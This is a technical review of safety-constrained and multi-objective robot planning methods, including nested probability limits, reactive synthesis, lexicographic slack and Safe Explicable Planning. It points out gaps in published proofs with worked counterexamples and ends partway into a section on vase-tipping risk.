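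Fu and Topcu treat the probability of satisfying the task formula as an objective to trade against a human operator's effort, rather than as a constraint. In their example, a robot arm packs small and large objects, and the planner decides when to ask for the operator's attention. A pick succeeds 85% of the time for small objects and 50% for large ones when the arm works alone, and 95% and 75% when the operator controls it remotely. A designer who needs a minimum probability can set it as a constraint instead, and Etessami and colleagues showed that linear programming handles several such constraints at once.

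None of this rules out the 50/50 lottery, because its collision probability is 5% when the cart sets off, and the limit applies only then.

### Limits on the risk the cart runs into later

A designer who objects to the lottery can limit the risk in the situations the cart reaches along the way. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) allows this because it lets one probability limit be nested inside another. For example, the designer can require that, with probability at least 95%, the cart is always in a state from which its chance of avoiding a collision is at least 95%.

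Suppose the model has a separate state for the start of each route. On the middle route the chance of avoiding a collision is 96%, so only the 4% of runs that end in a collision break the requirement. The lottery puts half its runs at the start of the fast route, where that chance is only 90%. Those runs break the inner limit immediately, so the lottery fails.

Nested limits make planning much harder. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that it is unknown whether an algorithm can always find a policy for a PCTL formula when policies may randomise and use memory. For slightly richer languages, no such algorithm exists. The paper therefore uses a restricted part of PCTL that still allows nesting.

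The algorithm keeps a list of achievable scores for each state. Each entry gives a lower bound on the probability of each condition and records which inner limits are met. The list begins with what the robot can achieve with certainty. In each round, the algorithm considers a choice of actions in a state, picks one entry for each possible next state, and averages their probabilities. If the average for an inner condition reaches its limit, the algorithm marks that limit as met, and the state can then count as acceptable for the outer condition. The algorithm then discards dominated entries and repeats. The robot uses its current entry as its memory while carrying out the plan.

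Every entry corresponds to a real policy, so stopping early is safe. Ohlmann and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds if some policy meets all the limits with a little to spare. The proof doesn't cover a limit set at the exact edge of what is possible. The algorithm as printed runs until it succeeds, so it never reports that a limit is impossible.

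The policy that best satisfies a nested limit isn't always the one with the lowest overall risk. In one small example, the inner limit requires at least a 7/12 chance of avoiding danger. The policy with the lowest overall risk avoids danger on three-quarters of its runs but stays in acceptable states on only half, while another policy stays in them on two-thirds. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid with a slippery floor and a wall down the middle, the best policy for the nested limit takes the right-hand corridor. Ohlmann and colleagues acknowledge that it reaches the unsafe edges more often on average than a policy that takes the left-hand corridor, although it enters high-risk positions less often.

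Nested limits also change the shape of the Pareto front. When scores are ordinary expectations, randomising between policies makes the set of achievable scores convex, but an inner limit is a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the inner limit requires at least 60%, and from some state one policy passes with 70% while another fails with 40%. If a fair coin flip chooses between them and the result isn't recorded, the mixture reaches 55%, so it fails rather than passing half the time.

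The fronts that Ohlmann and colleagues plot are therefore staircases, and one of them, for a 9 × 10 grid with a gap in the wall, is clearly not convex. The researchers leave the points unconnected because a line between two points would imply scores that perhaps no policy achieves. One axis shows the probability that a policy can guarantee for the whole formula, and the other shows a quantity that the algorithm uses only in its own calculations, so the plots don't show trade-offs between safety and speed.

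### Conditions that every run must meet

A probability limit requires probabilities, and nobody has good ones for when a person will step into a doorway. Reactive synthesis doesn't need them. It treats the surroundings as an opponent that may make any move the model allows, and looks for a strategy that meets the condition whichever of those moves occur. If the condition is "never collide", only the slow route qualifies, because a collision is possible on the fast and middle routes.

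Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) combine this approach with a Pareto front in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Their robot learns its task from demonstrations and must also satisfy a separate safety formula written by the designer. The formula matters because the learning algorithm can miss a rule. In one grid world, a robot that gets wet has to dry off on a carpet before it charges. With an aggressive setting and five demonstrations, the algorithm learned a task that only required reaching a charger. When the safety formula was built into the learning, the learned task kept the drying rule.

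The planner then combines the learned task with a model in which the robot and its surroundings take turns. It compares strategies on the robot's costs, such as energy, and on how far the robot departs from the demonstrators' preferences. For each strategy, it considers the highest value each cost could reach, whatever happens in the surroundings.

The algorithm works backwards from the finished task. For each state it keeps a list of the cost pairs that the robot can guarantee, where (5, 5) means that neither cost will exceed 5. At the finish the list contains only (0, 0), and everywhere else it begins at infinity. In each round, the algorithm adds the cost of every move to the pairs for the state that the move leads to. It then combines the results according to whose turn it is:

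- If the robot moves, it can choose whichever option it likes, so the algorithm takes the union of the guarantees.
- If the surroundings move, the robot needs a guarantee that holds after every possible move, so the algorithm takes the intersection.

It deletes the dominated pairs and repeats until the lists stop changing. The robot isn't guaranteed to finish from a state that is still at infinity, for example because the surroundings can keep it going in circles.

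In one of their examples, the surroundings choose between two states. The robot can guarantee costs of at most (5, 5) from the first state, and either (1, 10) or (10, 1) from the second. Before the choice, it can therefore guarantee (5, 10) or (10, 5), but not (5, 5). The bound (5, 10) is correct even if no run costs exactly that. If the robot aims for (1, 10) in the second state, a run costs at most (5, 5) or at most (1, 10), depending on which state the surroundings choose, and (5, 10) is the lowest pair that covers both.

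The robot can need memory to achieve a guarantee of this kind. Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, study essentially the same games and use the same backward calculation. In their example, the opponent first chooses a leg that costs (4, 2) or one that costs (2, 4). The robot later chooses between the same two costs at a junction, and the remaining steps add (2, 2). If the robot picks the cost the opponent didn't, the total is always (8, 8). If it always picks the same one, the opponent can match it and push one of the totals to 10. So the robot can guarantee (8, 8) only if it remembers which leg the opponent chose.

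This exposes a gap in the method of Watanabe and colleagues. They define strategies that may depend on the whole history, but their procedure for building a strategy stores only one action per state. On Brihaye and Goeminne's example, it would correctly calculate the guarantee (8, 8) but return a strategy that doesn't meet it. Choosing each action according to the costs accumulated so far, as Brihaye and Goeminne do, fixes the problem.

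Watanabe and colleagues also state that their algorithm finds the front in polynomial time, but this is best understood as a bound on the number of rounds. Brihaye and Goeminne prove that, even with two costs, deciding whether the robot can guarantee a given pair is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their own algorithm takes exponential time in general. The number of rounds stays small, but the lists of undominated pairs can become extremely long, which makes each round slow.

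The definition of optimality also has a problem. Watanabe and colleagues require only weak Pareto optimality, which would allow a strategy that wastes energy for no gain in preference.

The method still worked on problems of moderate size. In one example, an underwater vehicle had to catch moving fish and visit a shipwreck, and the model had nearly 600,000 possible moves. Finding the Pareto front took about 18 minutes on a laptop. The vehicle finished the task within its guaranteed costs in all 1,000 simulated runs, but this was a mild test because the surroundings moved at random and so rarely made the worst moves.

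In another experiment, a robot arm mixed cocktails next to a person who might borrow a bottle. In one run, the arm moved a bottle it didn't need yet, so that it would have less far to travel if the person took a different one. The model assumed that the person could not interrupt while the arm was holding a bottle, could not take the same bottle twice, and had to return it within two of the robot's steps. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who keeps the bottle longer. Without probabilities, the designer doesn't have to estimate how often people do things, but still has to list everything they might do. If the list is too short, the guarantee won't cover some real cases. If the list includes a person who may jump in front of the cart at any moment, the planner may find no strategy.

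### Safety first, with some slack

A designer can also rank the objectives strictly, so that the robot makes the first cost as low as possible and uses the second only to break ties. This makes planning easier. Brihaye and Goeminne show that their games then take polynomial time to solve and that one action per state is enough. But strict ranking is crude because it accepts any increase in the second cost to lower the first even slightly. The cart would take the slow route even if it took ten hours, because every other route has some chance of a collision.

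Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relax the ranking of objectives with slack, the amount of value that the robot may give up on one objective to do better on the next. The ranking can differ from state to state. Their example is a semi-autonomous car whose driver cares about both travel time and the effort of driving by hand.

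With a fixed ranking, the planner first solves the MDP for the top objective alone. This gives *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The planner then keeps an action only if

max_b *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − γ) × slack

and optimises the second objective using only the actions that remain. With more objectives, it repeats the filtering for each in turn.

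The factor 1 − γ keeps the total discounted loss within the slack. If every step loses at most (1 − γ) × slack, the discounted total is at most (1 − γ) × slack × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the slack. This bound holds from every starting state, and the resulting policy is deterministic.

The rule is often far stricter than the slack requires. Suppose that choosing a route is a single step, the slack is five percentage points of collision probability and γ is 0.9. Each choice may then add only half a point. The middle route's collision probability is four points higher than the slow route's, so the rule excludes it, even though the increase is within the slack and the cart chooses only once. The cart takes the slow route and arrives two minutes later than necessary.

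The rule can even return a dominated policy. Suppose that safety comes first, the slack is 1 and γ is again 0.9, so each step may lose at most 0.1 in safety. At the start, taking a ramp would lower safety by 0.2 and raise speed by 10. After that come ten doors, and hurrying through each lowers safety by 0.1 and raises speed by 1. The rule forbids the ramp but allows the hurrying, which lowers safety by about 0.59 in total after discounting and raises speed by about 5.9. Taking the ramp and not hurrying would lower safety by only 0.2, well within the slack, and raise speed by 10, so the forbidden policy is both safer and faster.

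In *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015), Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, two of whom had worked on the original rule, point out that a constrained MDP can express the same preference directly, by optimising the second objective while keeping the first within its slack. They conclude that this approach has strong guarantees that the earlier algorithm may lack, although the earlier algorithm did well in their experiments. The constrained version would accept the ramp, but it would also choose between routes at random again. With a slack of five points, the cart would take the fast route on half of its runs. The guarantee would also hold only from the chosen starting point. A designer who wants a fixed action in each state and a bound that holds from every state may reasonably prefer the original rule, though it is cruder.

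Slack also differs from a fixed limit when no route meets the limit. If crowds raise the lowest achievable collision probability to 7%, a planner with a 5% limit reports that no policy qualifies, and the cart stays where it is. A planner with five percentage points of slack always returns a policy, but in this case the slack would allow a collision probability of up to 12%.

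## Safe Explicable Planning: the theorems and their proofs

Safe Explicable Planning, the method of Hanni and colleagues, lets a robot depart from its own best policy to behave more as people expect, as long as it keeps at least a fraction δ of the best value it could have achieved. The designer picks δ. If δ is 0.85, for example, the robot must keep at least 85% of that value.

In the paper's opening example, a robot arm hands a box to a person sitting at a table. It can put the box at spot A, close to the person but next to a cup, or at spot B, farther away. If the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock. The person doesn't know whether the cup is full and expects the box at A. The robot should meet that expectation when the cup is empty and use B when it is full.

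Earlier explicable planners added a plan's cost to a weighted score for how far it departed from the expected plan. Hanni and colleagues object that this puts no limit on how much the robot gives up to behave as expected, so they replace the weight with a safety bound. They claim to prove that a slow search finds every Pareto-optimal policy within the bound and that a faster one finds a single such policy. The first proof holds once its induction is stated more carefully. The second proof has a gap, and the theorem is false.

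### Two models and one bound

The planner works with two MDPs that have the same states and actions. The robot's model contains the true transition probabilities and the designer's rewards and discount factor. The human's model contains what a person believes about all three. Any policy fits both models, so it has two values in every state. Let *R*(π, *s*) be the value of policy π from state *s* in the robot's model, and *H*(π, *s*) its value from *s* in the human's model. Let π₀ be the optimal policy in the robot's model. A policy is safe if

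*R*(π, *s*) ≥ δ × *R*(π₀, *s*) for every state *s*

where δ is above 0 and at most 1. The planner looks for safe policies that make *H* as high as possible, on the assumption that people expect a robot to do whatever would be best if their beliefs about it were true. It considers only policies that fix one action per state.

The usual linear program for constrained MDPs doesn't apply here, although the problem resembles a constrained MDP. The program's unknowns are the frequencies of each action in each state, and the same policy produces different frequencies in the robot's model and the human's.

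The bound applies in every state because a run may start in any of them. It therefore also holds at every later step, whatever happened earlier.

The theorems require an optimal value of zero or more in every state that the planner checks, because both searches start from π₀ and assume it is safe. If the best achievable value in some state is −10, a bound with δ = 0.85 requires at least −8.5 there, which no policy can reach, including π₀.

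### What the Pareto set compares

Maximising one value normally gives one best score, but Safe Explicable Planning uses a Pareto set because it compares policies separately from every starting state. One safe policy dominates another if its value in the human's model is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one.

Suppose a cart passes two blind corners on its way to a workbench, and that it may start before the first corner or between the two. Reaching the bench is worth 10. In the robot's model both corners are clear, and slowing down at one costs a tenth of the value still to come. The person watching believes that a cart which takes the first corner fast crashes half the time, that one which takes the second fast crashes one time in five, and that slowing down costs nothing. A crash is worth 0. Leaving discounting aside, the four policies have these values:

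| Slows at | Robot's model: before first corner | Robot's model: between corners | Human's model: before first corner | Human's model: between corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| First only | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Second only | 9 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

With δ = 0.85, a policy must earn a return of at least 8.5 from each starting point in the robot's model. The most cautious policy, which slows at both corners, earns only 8.1 from the first starting point, so it fails the safety bound. This happens because the bound limits lost return, and the robot's model contains no danger at the corners.

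Of the other three, slowing only at the first corner dominates slowing at neither. Slowing only at the first corner and slowing only at the second are incomparable, because the former is better when starting before the first corner and the latter is better when starting between the two. Both are in the Pareto set.

The planner uses the values in the robot's model only to decide whether a policy is safe, not to compare safe policies. Slowing at neither corner keeps 100% of the robot's best value, but a policy that keeps 90% dominates it. A policy that keeps 85% would dominate one that keeps 100% if people found it slightly more expected from one state and no less expected from the rest. The Pareto set therefore does not show the trade-off between safety and explicability, and nothing in it favours the safer of two safe policies. To see that trade-off, a designer has to run the planner again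 with other values of δ.

A policy can also be in the Pareto set because it does well from starting points that never occur. If every cart starts before the first corner, slowing only at the second corner is worse than slowing only at the first, with a value of 5 rather than 8 in the human's model. Something similar happens in the smallest test in the paper, where a robot crosses a 4 × 5 grid with a cliff along one side. At δ = 0.90 the Pareto set has three policies, worth 37.1, 28.8 and 13.6 in the human's model from the corner where the robot starts. The policies worth 28.8 and 13.6 are in the set only because they do slightly better from a few other squares. The quick search returned the one worth 28.8.

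The restriction to deterministic policies also matters. Suppose the cart always slows at the first corner and slows at the second with probability 5/9. In the robot's model, this policy has a value of exactly 8.5 from the first corner and about 9.4 from between the two corners, so it meets the bound. In the human's model, it has a value of about 9.1 from both places, so it dominates the policy of slowing only at the first corner, which is in the Pareto set.

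### Pruning actions

Before either search begins, the planner removes actions that no safe policy could use. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value in the robot's model of taking action *a* once in state *s* and following π₀ afterwards. The planner removes *a* from *s* if

*Q*(*s*, *a*) < δ × *R*(π₀, *s*)

The paper's first lemma is that pruning an action *a* in state *s* when *Q*(*s*, *a*) is below the bound for *s* never removes a safe policy. If a policy π uses such an action in *s*, it can do no better than π₀ after that step, so *R*(π, *s*) is at most *Q*(*s*, *a*). *R*(π, *s*) is therefore also below the bound, and π is unsafe.

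The proof shows that π violates the bound in *s* itself, so the proof works only if the bound applies there. Suppose the designer applied the bound only in the states where runs begin, and the cart entered a side room on one run in ten. An action that halves the remaining value in that room would reduce the value from the start by roughly 5%, so a policy that used it would satisfy the bound at δ = 0.85. Pruning would still remove the action, because the action preserves only 50% of the value in the room, and might remove a Pareto-optimal policy with it.

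The converse of the lemma is false because individually acceptable losses compound. Slowing at either corner keeps 90% of the remaining value, so both actions pass at δ = 0.85, but the policy that slows at both keeps only 81%. So the planner still has to check whole policies.

Wray and colleagues, whose slack rule inspired the pruning step, avoid that check by dividing the slack across all future steps. Hanni and colleagues translate this into their own setting by replacing δ in the pruning test with

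1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ)

With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.85, the stricter test keeps an action only if its value is at least 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925 of the best value, while the test in Safe Explicable Planning requires only 0.85. The stricter test would remove slowing at either corner and leave only the policy that slows at neither, which isn't in the Pareto set. Hanni and colleagues reject this test because it can discard safe policies.

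The translated threshold doesn't guarantee the bound either. The original slack is a fixed amount, but here the permitted loss is a percentage of the current state's value, which usually rises as the robot nears its goal. Suppose the robot is 22 steps from its goal, and a careless action at each step has a 0.75% chance of ending the run with no reward. Each careless action keeps 99.25% of the best value, so it passes the test. But 22 in a row keep only 0.9925²², or about 84.7%, which is below the required 85%. A planner with a percentage bound therefore can't rely on this threshold and still has to check whole policies.

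### Why the exact search misses nothing

The exact search, which Hanni and colleagues call policy descent tree search, starts from π₀. From each policy it reaches, it tries changing the action in one state to another surviving action that is no better in the robot's model, assuming the robot follows the current policy afterwards. If the new policy is unsafe, the search drops it without trying further changes to it. Otherwise, the search compares it with the undominated policies found so far and keeps it for further changes.

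Hanni and colleagues considered working in the opposite direction, starting from the policy people expect most and improving it in the robot's model until it became safe. They rejected this because it can miss members of the Pareto set.

The second lemma in *Safe Explicable Planning* justifies stopping the search at an unsafe policy. Suppose policy π′ differs from π only in state *s*, where its action is no better than π's if the robot follows π afterwards. Using the new action on the first visit to *s* and then returning to π can't raise the value from any state. The same is true of using it on the first *n* visits, for any *n*, and as *n* grows, this approaches following π′. Hence π′ is no better than π from any state. Values in the robot's model never rise as the search moves down, so every policy below an unsafe one is also unsafe.

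The remaining step is to show that the search can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. The simplest way is to prove the stronger claim that it reaches every safe policy.

Let σ be a safe policy that differs from π₀ in *k* states. In at least one of those states, taking π₀'s action and then following σ must be no worse in the robot's model than following σ throughout. Otherwise π₀'s action would be strictly worse in all *k* states, and switching all of them would lower the value. This is impossible because switching all of them gives π₀, which is optimal.

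Switching the action in that one state gives a policy π. By the reverse of the lemma, which is the standard policy improvement theorem, π is at least as good as σ from every state in the robot's model. Since σ is safe, π is safe too. It differs from π₀ in only *k* − 1 states. Undoing the switch is one of the downward changes that the search tries. σ's old action is not strictly better in that state when π is followed afterwards, because otherwise σ would have a higher value there than π. The action also survived pruning, because a safe policy uses it. So if the search reaches π, it also reaches σ. Repeating the argument *k* times leads back to π₀, where the search starts.

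Because the search evaluates every safe policy and keeps the undominated ones, it returns the whole Pareto set. "Safe Explicable Planning" gives a similar argument but assumes that the search has already reached every policy that differs from π₀ in *k* states. The search may miss some of these because it never continues from unsafe policies. The intermediate policies also needn't be Pareto-optimal, so an induction over the Pareto set alone wouldn't work. An induction over all safe policies avoids both problems.

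The printed algorithm needs two small repairs. It never adds π₀ to the list of candidates, so with δ = 1 and a single optimal policy it would return an empty set. It also doesn't record which policies it has seen, so it could alternate forever between two tied policies. The published results suggest that the program used in the experiments handles both cases.

The same proof shows why the exact search is slow. It has to evaluate every safe policy, and in most problems their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

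### Where the greedy proof fails

For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues offer a greedy search that keeps only one policy at a time. It also starts from π₀ but tries to improve the policy's value in the human's model. It goes through the states and surviving actions, and accepts a change if the new action is at least as good in the human's model and the resulting policy is still safe. It repeats this until nothing changes.

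This works at the two corners. The search starts with a policy that slows at neither corner. Slowing at either one is safe and raises the value in the human's model, so the search accepts whichever it tries first and then rejects the other. Both possible results are Pareto-optimal, but the order in which the program lists the states determines whether the policy's value before the first corner is 8 or 5.

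The paper's second theorem is that the greedy search always returns a member of the Pareto set. The proof is by contradiction. If the search stopped at a policy π that some safe policy σ dominates, σ would be better than π in the human's model, so switching to σ's action would be an improvement in at least one state. The search would then have made that switch instead of stopping.

The first half of this argument is correct. If none of σ's actions improved on π's, σ couldn't have a higher value from any state. But the search accepts a change only if the result is safe. The proof assumes σ is safe, so making all the changes together is safe. It doesn't follow that any one improving change is safe by itself.

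The theorem fails in a corridor with two squares, a counterexample constructed for this reference. Square *x* is on the left and square *y* is on the right, with an exit at each end. Going right from *x* leads to *y*, and going left from *y* leads to *x*. Both discount factors are 0.95 and δ is 0.85. In the robot's model, the left exit is worth 9 and the right exit is worth 10.

The person has a mistaken idea of the layout. In the human's model, going right from *x* ends the run with 5, and going left from *x* leads to *y*. Going right from *y* ends the run with 1, and going left from *y* ends it with 10. The four policies then have these values:

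| At *x* | At *y* | Robot's model: from *x* | Robot's model: from *y* | Human's model: from *x* | Human's model: from *y* | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 9 | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | Yes |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Left | Left | 9 | 8.55 | 9.5 | 10 | Yes |

Always going right is optimal in the robot's model, so the bound is 0.85 × 9.5 = 8.075 at *x* and 8.5 at *y*. Pruning removes nothing, because going left once keeps about 95% of the best value at *x* and 90% at *y*.

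The greedy search starts with always going right and has two changes to try. Going left at *x* lowers the value there in the human's model from 5 to 0.95, so the search rejects it. Going left at *y* raises the value there from 1 to 10, but the robot would then go right at *x* and left at *y*, moving between the two squares forever and earning nothing. That policy is unsafe, so the search rejects this change too and returns the policy it started with. But always going left is safe and dominates the returned policy, since in the human's model it is worth 9.5 at *x* and 10 at *y*, compared with 5 and 1.

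The exact search finds the better policy by changing *x* and then *y*. Changing *x* alone gives a safe policy with a lower value in the human's model, which means people would find it stranger than the original. The greedy search never accepts a change that lowers this value, so it can't take this path.

Loosening the bound wouldn't help, because the shuttling policy is worth 0 and is therefore unsafe at every permitted δ. The greedy search returns the same dominated policy whenever δ is 0.855 or less. Above 0.855, the returned policy is Pareto-optimal, but only because the better policy, always going left, no longer meets the bound. The shortfall can also be arbitrarily large. If the person thought that going left from *y* was worth 1,000, the greedy search would still return the policy worth 5 and 1, even though a safe policy was worth 950 and 1,000.

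The search's result is still safe, because the search checks the bound in every state before it accepts a change. The result is also at least as expected as π₀ from every state, and no single safe change would improve it. The theorem holds when every combination of the surviving actions is safe, since an improving change is then always safe. This condition is met at δ = 1, where only optimal actions survive and any combination of them is optimal. The condition can fail at lower δ, where the robot has some freedom to meet people's expectations.

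Hanni and colleagues report that the greedy search did return members of the Pareto set in the cliff worlds. But they also used it in their experiment with a real robot, so a designer can't cite the theorem as proof that the robot's behaviour was Pareto-optimal.

"Safe Explicable Planning", by Hanni and colleagues, doesn't seem to have a published correction. Its proceedings page showed no erratum as of April 2026, and the longer version with the full proofs still contains the theorem. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) return to the problem and describe the original search as intractable in large, continuous MDPs, but they don't appear to mention an error. In a notice last updated in February 2026, Skysong Innovations still advertises proofs of Pareto optimality. It also calls the single-policy method "approximate", which is more accurate than the theorem.

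### The cliff and the wumpus

Hanni and colleagues tested both searches in three simulated worlds. Two are grids in which a robot has to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff. In the robot's model, it can walk along the edge without slipping, and every step costs 1. In the human's model, the robot may slip, and squares nearer the cliff cost more, up to 10 for those next to the edge. The robot's best policy follows the edge, but people would expect it to stay as far away as possible. The small grid has 16 squares where the robot must choose an action, and the large one, which is 4 × 100, has 301.

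The third world, which has 2,116 states, is a 5 × 5 cave with gold coins, an exit and a monster called a wumpus that always moves towards the robot. The robot receives a reward of 30 for a coin, 100 for leaving the cave and −100 for meeting the wumpus. The robot's moves always succeed in its own model but are uncertain in the human's model, so going near the wumpus looks riskier to the human. To make planning manageable in the large cliff world and the cave, the researchers grouped the states into 10 and 15 clusters respectively and gave every state in a cluster the same action.

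The results with pruning, on a laptop, were as follows:

| World | δ | Exact: policies | Exact: minutes | Pareto set | Greedy: policies | Greedy: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 | 17 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
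| Small cliff | 0.85 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Large cliff | 1.00 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Large cliff | 0.97 | 620 | 7.1 | 1 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Large cliff | 0.93 | 2,048 | 22.8 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
| Wumpus | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wumpus | 0.97 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
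| Wumpus | 0.95 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Wumpus | 0.93 | 179 | 4.1 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Wumpus | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

The exact search took about 90 minutes on the small cliff world, which has 16 states, at δ = 0.90. This world has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies, and pruning at this bound leaves about a billion. Checking all the remaining policies at the speed of the exact search, roughly 27 a second, would take more than a year.

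In the small cliff world, most of the saving comes from stopping at unsafe policies, because pruning alone helps much less as the bound loosens. Without pruning, the exact search took 102 minutes at δ = 0.90. In the cave, however, pruning cut the search at δ = 0.90 from about six hours to 42 minutes.

The small cliff world also provides a check on the theory. Without pruning, the exact search evaluated 8,448 policies at δ = 1.00, and this number follows from the shape of the grid. Eight of the 16 squares have two equally short ways to the goal and the other eight have one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 optimal policies. Another 8,192 policies differ from an optimal one by a single bad action. The total is 8,448, as expected for a search that evaluates every safe policy and stops at the first unsafe one.

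The count was still 8,448 at δ = 0.95 and δ = 0.93, so no more policies had become safe. A detour in this grid adds at least two moves, and apparently even the smallest detour breaks a 7% limit from some square. Setting δ to 0.93 therefore gave the robot no room to keep away from the edge, because every safe policy still took a shortest path. The robot could only choose, among the shortest paths, the one that people found least surprising. At δ = 0.90, detours became possible and the running time rose from four minutes to 90.

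The Pareto set can shrink when lowering δ makes more policies safe, because a newly safe policy can dominate old members. In the large cliff world, the set shrinks from three policies to two when δ falls from 0.95 to 0.93. In the example with two corners, lowering δ to 0.81 admits the policy that slows at both, which dominates all the others.

In the cave at δ = 0.90, 197 of the 729 policies evaluated are Pareto-optimal. So many qualify because policies are compared from about two thousand states, and two policies can easily each be better from some of them. To choose among the 197, Hanni and colleagues scored each one by the robot's average distance from the wumpus along its most likely path. The winner looks like a sensible compromise because it collects both coins while keeping away from the wumpus, whereas the policy people expect most collects only one. The preference for distance came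 from this extra score, and the Pareto guarantee applies equally to the other 196 policies.

### Grouping states into clusters

The results for the two larger worlds depend on the clusters. With four actions in each of 301 states, the large cliff world has 4³⁰¹ deterministic policies. Grouping the states into 10 clusters reduces this to 4¹⁰, or about a million. The researchers chose the clusters by hand, using features such as the distance to the cliff or the direction of the wumpus.

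Hanni and colleagues argue that their guarantees still hold if the states in each cluster are "correlated" in action selection, meaning that any reasonable policy would take the same action in all of them. They leave open what happens when this is only roughly true.

At best, the guarantee then covers a smaller class of policies. If all the squares along the edge form one cluster, the robot can't follow the edge for half the distance and then turn away from it. A policy that does so might be safe and dominate every policy the search returns.

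The exact search can also miss safe policies within the smaller class. The proof that it reaches every safe policy relies on changing the action in one state at a time, but a search over clusters has to change the action in every state of a cluster at once. Such a change can improve the policy in some states while making it much worse in others.

A corridor with three squares, also this reference's own example, shows the problem. The left exit is worth 9, the right exit is worth 10, γ is 0.95 and δ is 0.80. The two end squares form one cluster and the middle square forms another. In the robot's model, the best policy is to go right everywhere, which gives values of 9.025, 9.5 and 10 from left to right. Going left everywhere gives 9, 8.55 and about 8.12, so it is safe. Both policies take the same action throughout each cluster, as the method requires.

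The search starts with the policy of going right everywhere and can change the action for either cluster. If it changes only the end squares, the robot moves back and forth between the middle and right-hand squares forever. If it changes only the middle square, the robot does the same between the middle and left-hand squares. Both policies are unsafe, so the search stops with the policy it started from. If people expect the robot to leave by the left exit, the exact search over clusters will return a dominated policy, although the same search over the three separate squares would find the better one.

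## Whether a bound on return is a bound on harm

Safe Explicable Planning counts a policy as safe if its return is at least a fraction δ of the best return available in the robot's model. Return measures how well the task goes, and the bound contains no separate term for injuries or breakages. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return, in which case the bound would exclude it.

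A bound on return limits harm only if the robot's model includes the harm as a possible outcome, with about the right probability, and the reward function penalizes it enough that any policy with an unacceptable chance of harm loses more than 1 − δ of the best return. Hanni and colleagues describe safety as correlated with return, but a correlation allows exceptions, so some unacceptable policies could still meet the bound.

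In the wumpus cave, one of the paper's test worlds, the floor on expected return can exclude a cautious policy and admit a risky one. Ignoring discounting and a small penalty per step, leaving the cave with both coins is worth 160 and leaving with one is worth 130. At δ = 0.90, a policy must have an expected return of at least 144 to count as safe, so one that skips the second coin to avoid the wumpus counts as unsafe. A policy that collects both coins but then meets the wumpus on 8% of its runs counts as safe, because those runs are worth −40, the rest are worth 160, and the average is exactly 144. The planner's policies may have been much less risky than this, but δ did not require them to be.

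### The napkin and the vase

Hanni and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot, a Kinova MOVO, which has arms on a mobile base. The robot had to fetch a napkin from a side table for a person at a dining table. She expected it to put the napkin beside her plate, because she didn't know that a vase of water restricted the arm's movement.

In the robot's model, which Hanni and colleagues give in an appendix, putting the napkin anywhere on the dining table earns 10, tipping the vase earns −10, and either event ends the run. In the human's model, the napkin earns 10 beside the plate and nothing elsewhere. In the robot's model, reaching straight past the vase always tips it, so the return is negative and no permitted δ would allow the action. The assumption that unsafe behaviour earns a low return therefore holds for this action.

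The robot's own best plan was to pick up the napkin and put it next to the vase, away from the person. With δ = 0.85, the robot picked up the napkin, drove its base around to the person's side and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ = 0.80, it first moved the vase out of the way, then fetched the napkin and put it beside the plate.

Moving the vase is risky. In the robot's model each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, tips the vase with probability 0.05 and otherwise changes nothing. If the robot keeps trying until something happens, the probability *p* of tipping the vase satisfies

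*p* = 0.05 + 0.05*p*

which gives about 5.3%. Without discounting, the plan is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.053, or about 8.95. That is 89% of the best return and would pass at δ = 0.85 as well, so the tipping risk alone doesn't explain why the robot moved the vase only under the looser bound. Discounting may explain it. Hanni and colleagues don't give the discount factor for this experiment, but with a factor of 0.95 the extra step and the tipping risk together would leave about 84% of the best return, which fails at 0.85 and passes at 0.80. Driving round would keep about 94%.

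The risk to the vase may also have brought no benefit. Moving the vase and moving the base each add one step to the plan, and in the human's model as printed, both steps succeed 90% of the time and have no penalty. The two plans therefore seem equally expected from the start of the task. Both are safe under the looser bound, and the greedy search accepts a change that leaves the value in the human's model the same. It could therefore swap a plan with no risk to the vase for one that tips it in one run in 19.

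Hanni and colleagues show one behaviour for each bound but don't report how many trials they ran or how often the vase tipped. A short series of successful runs would be weak evidence anyway, because if the true tipping probability is 5.3%, the vase survives 20 runs in a row about a third of the time.

### How often the vase may fall

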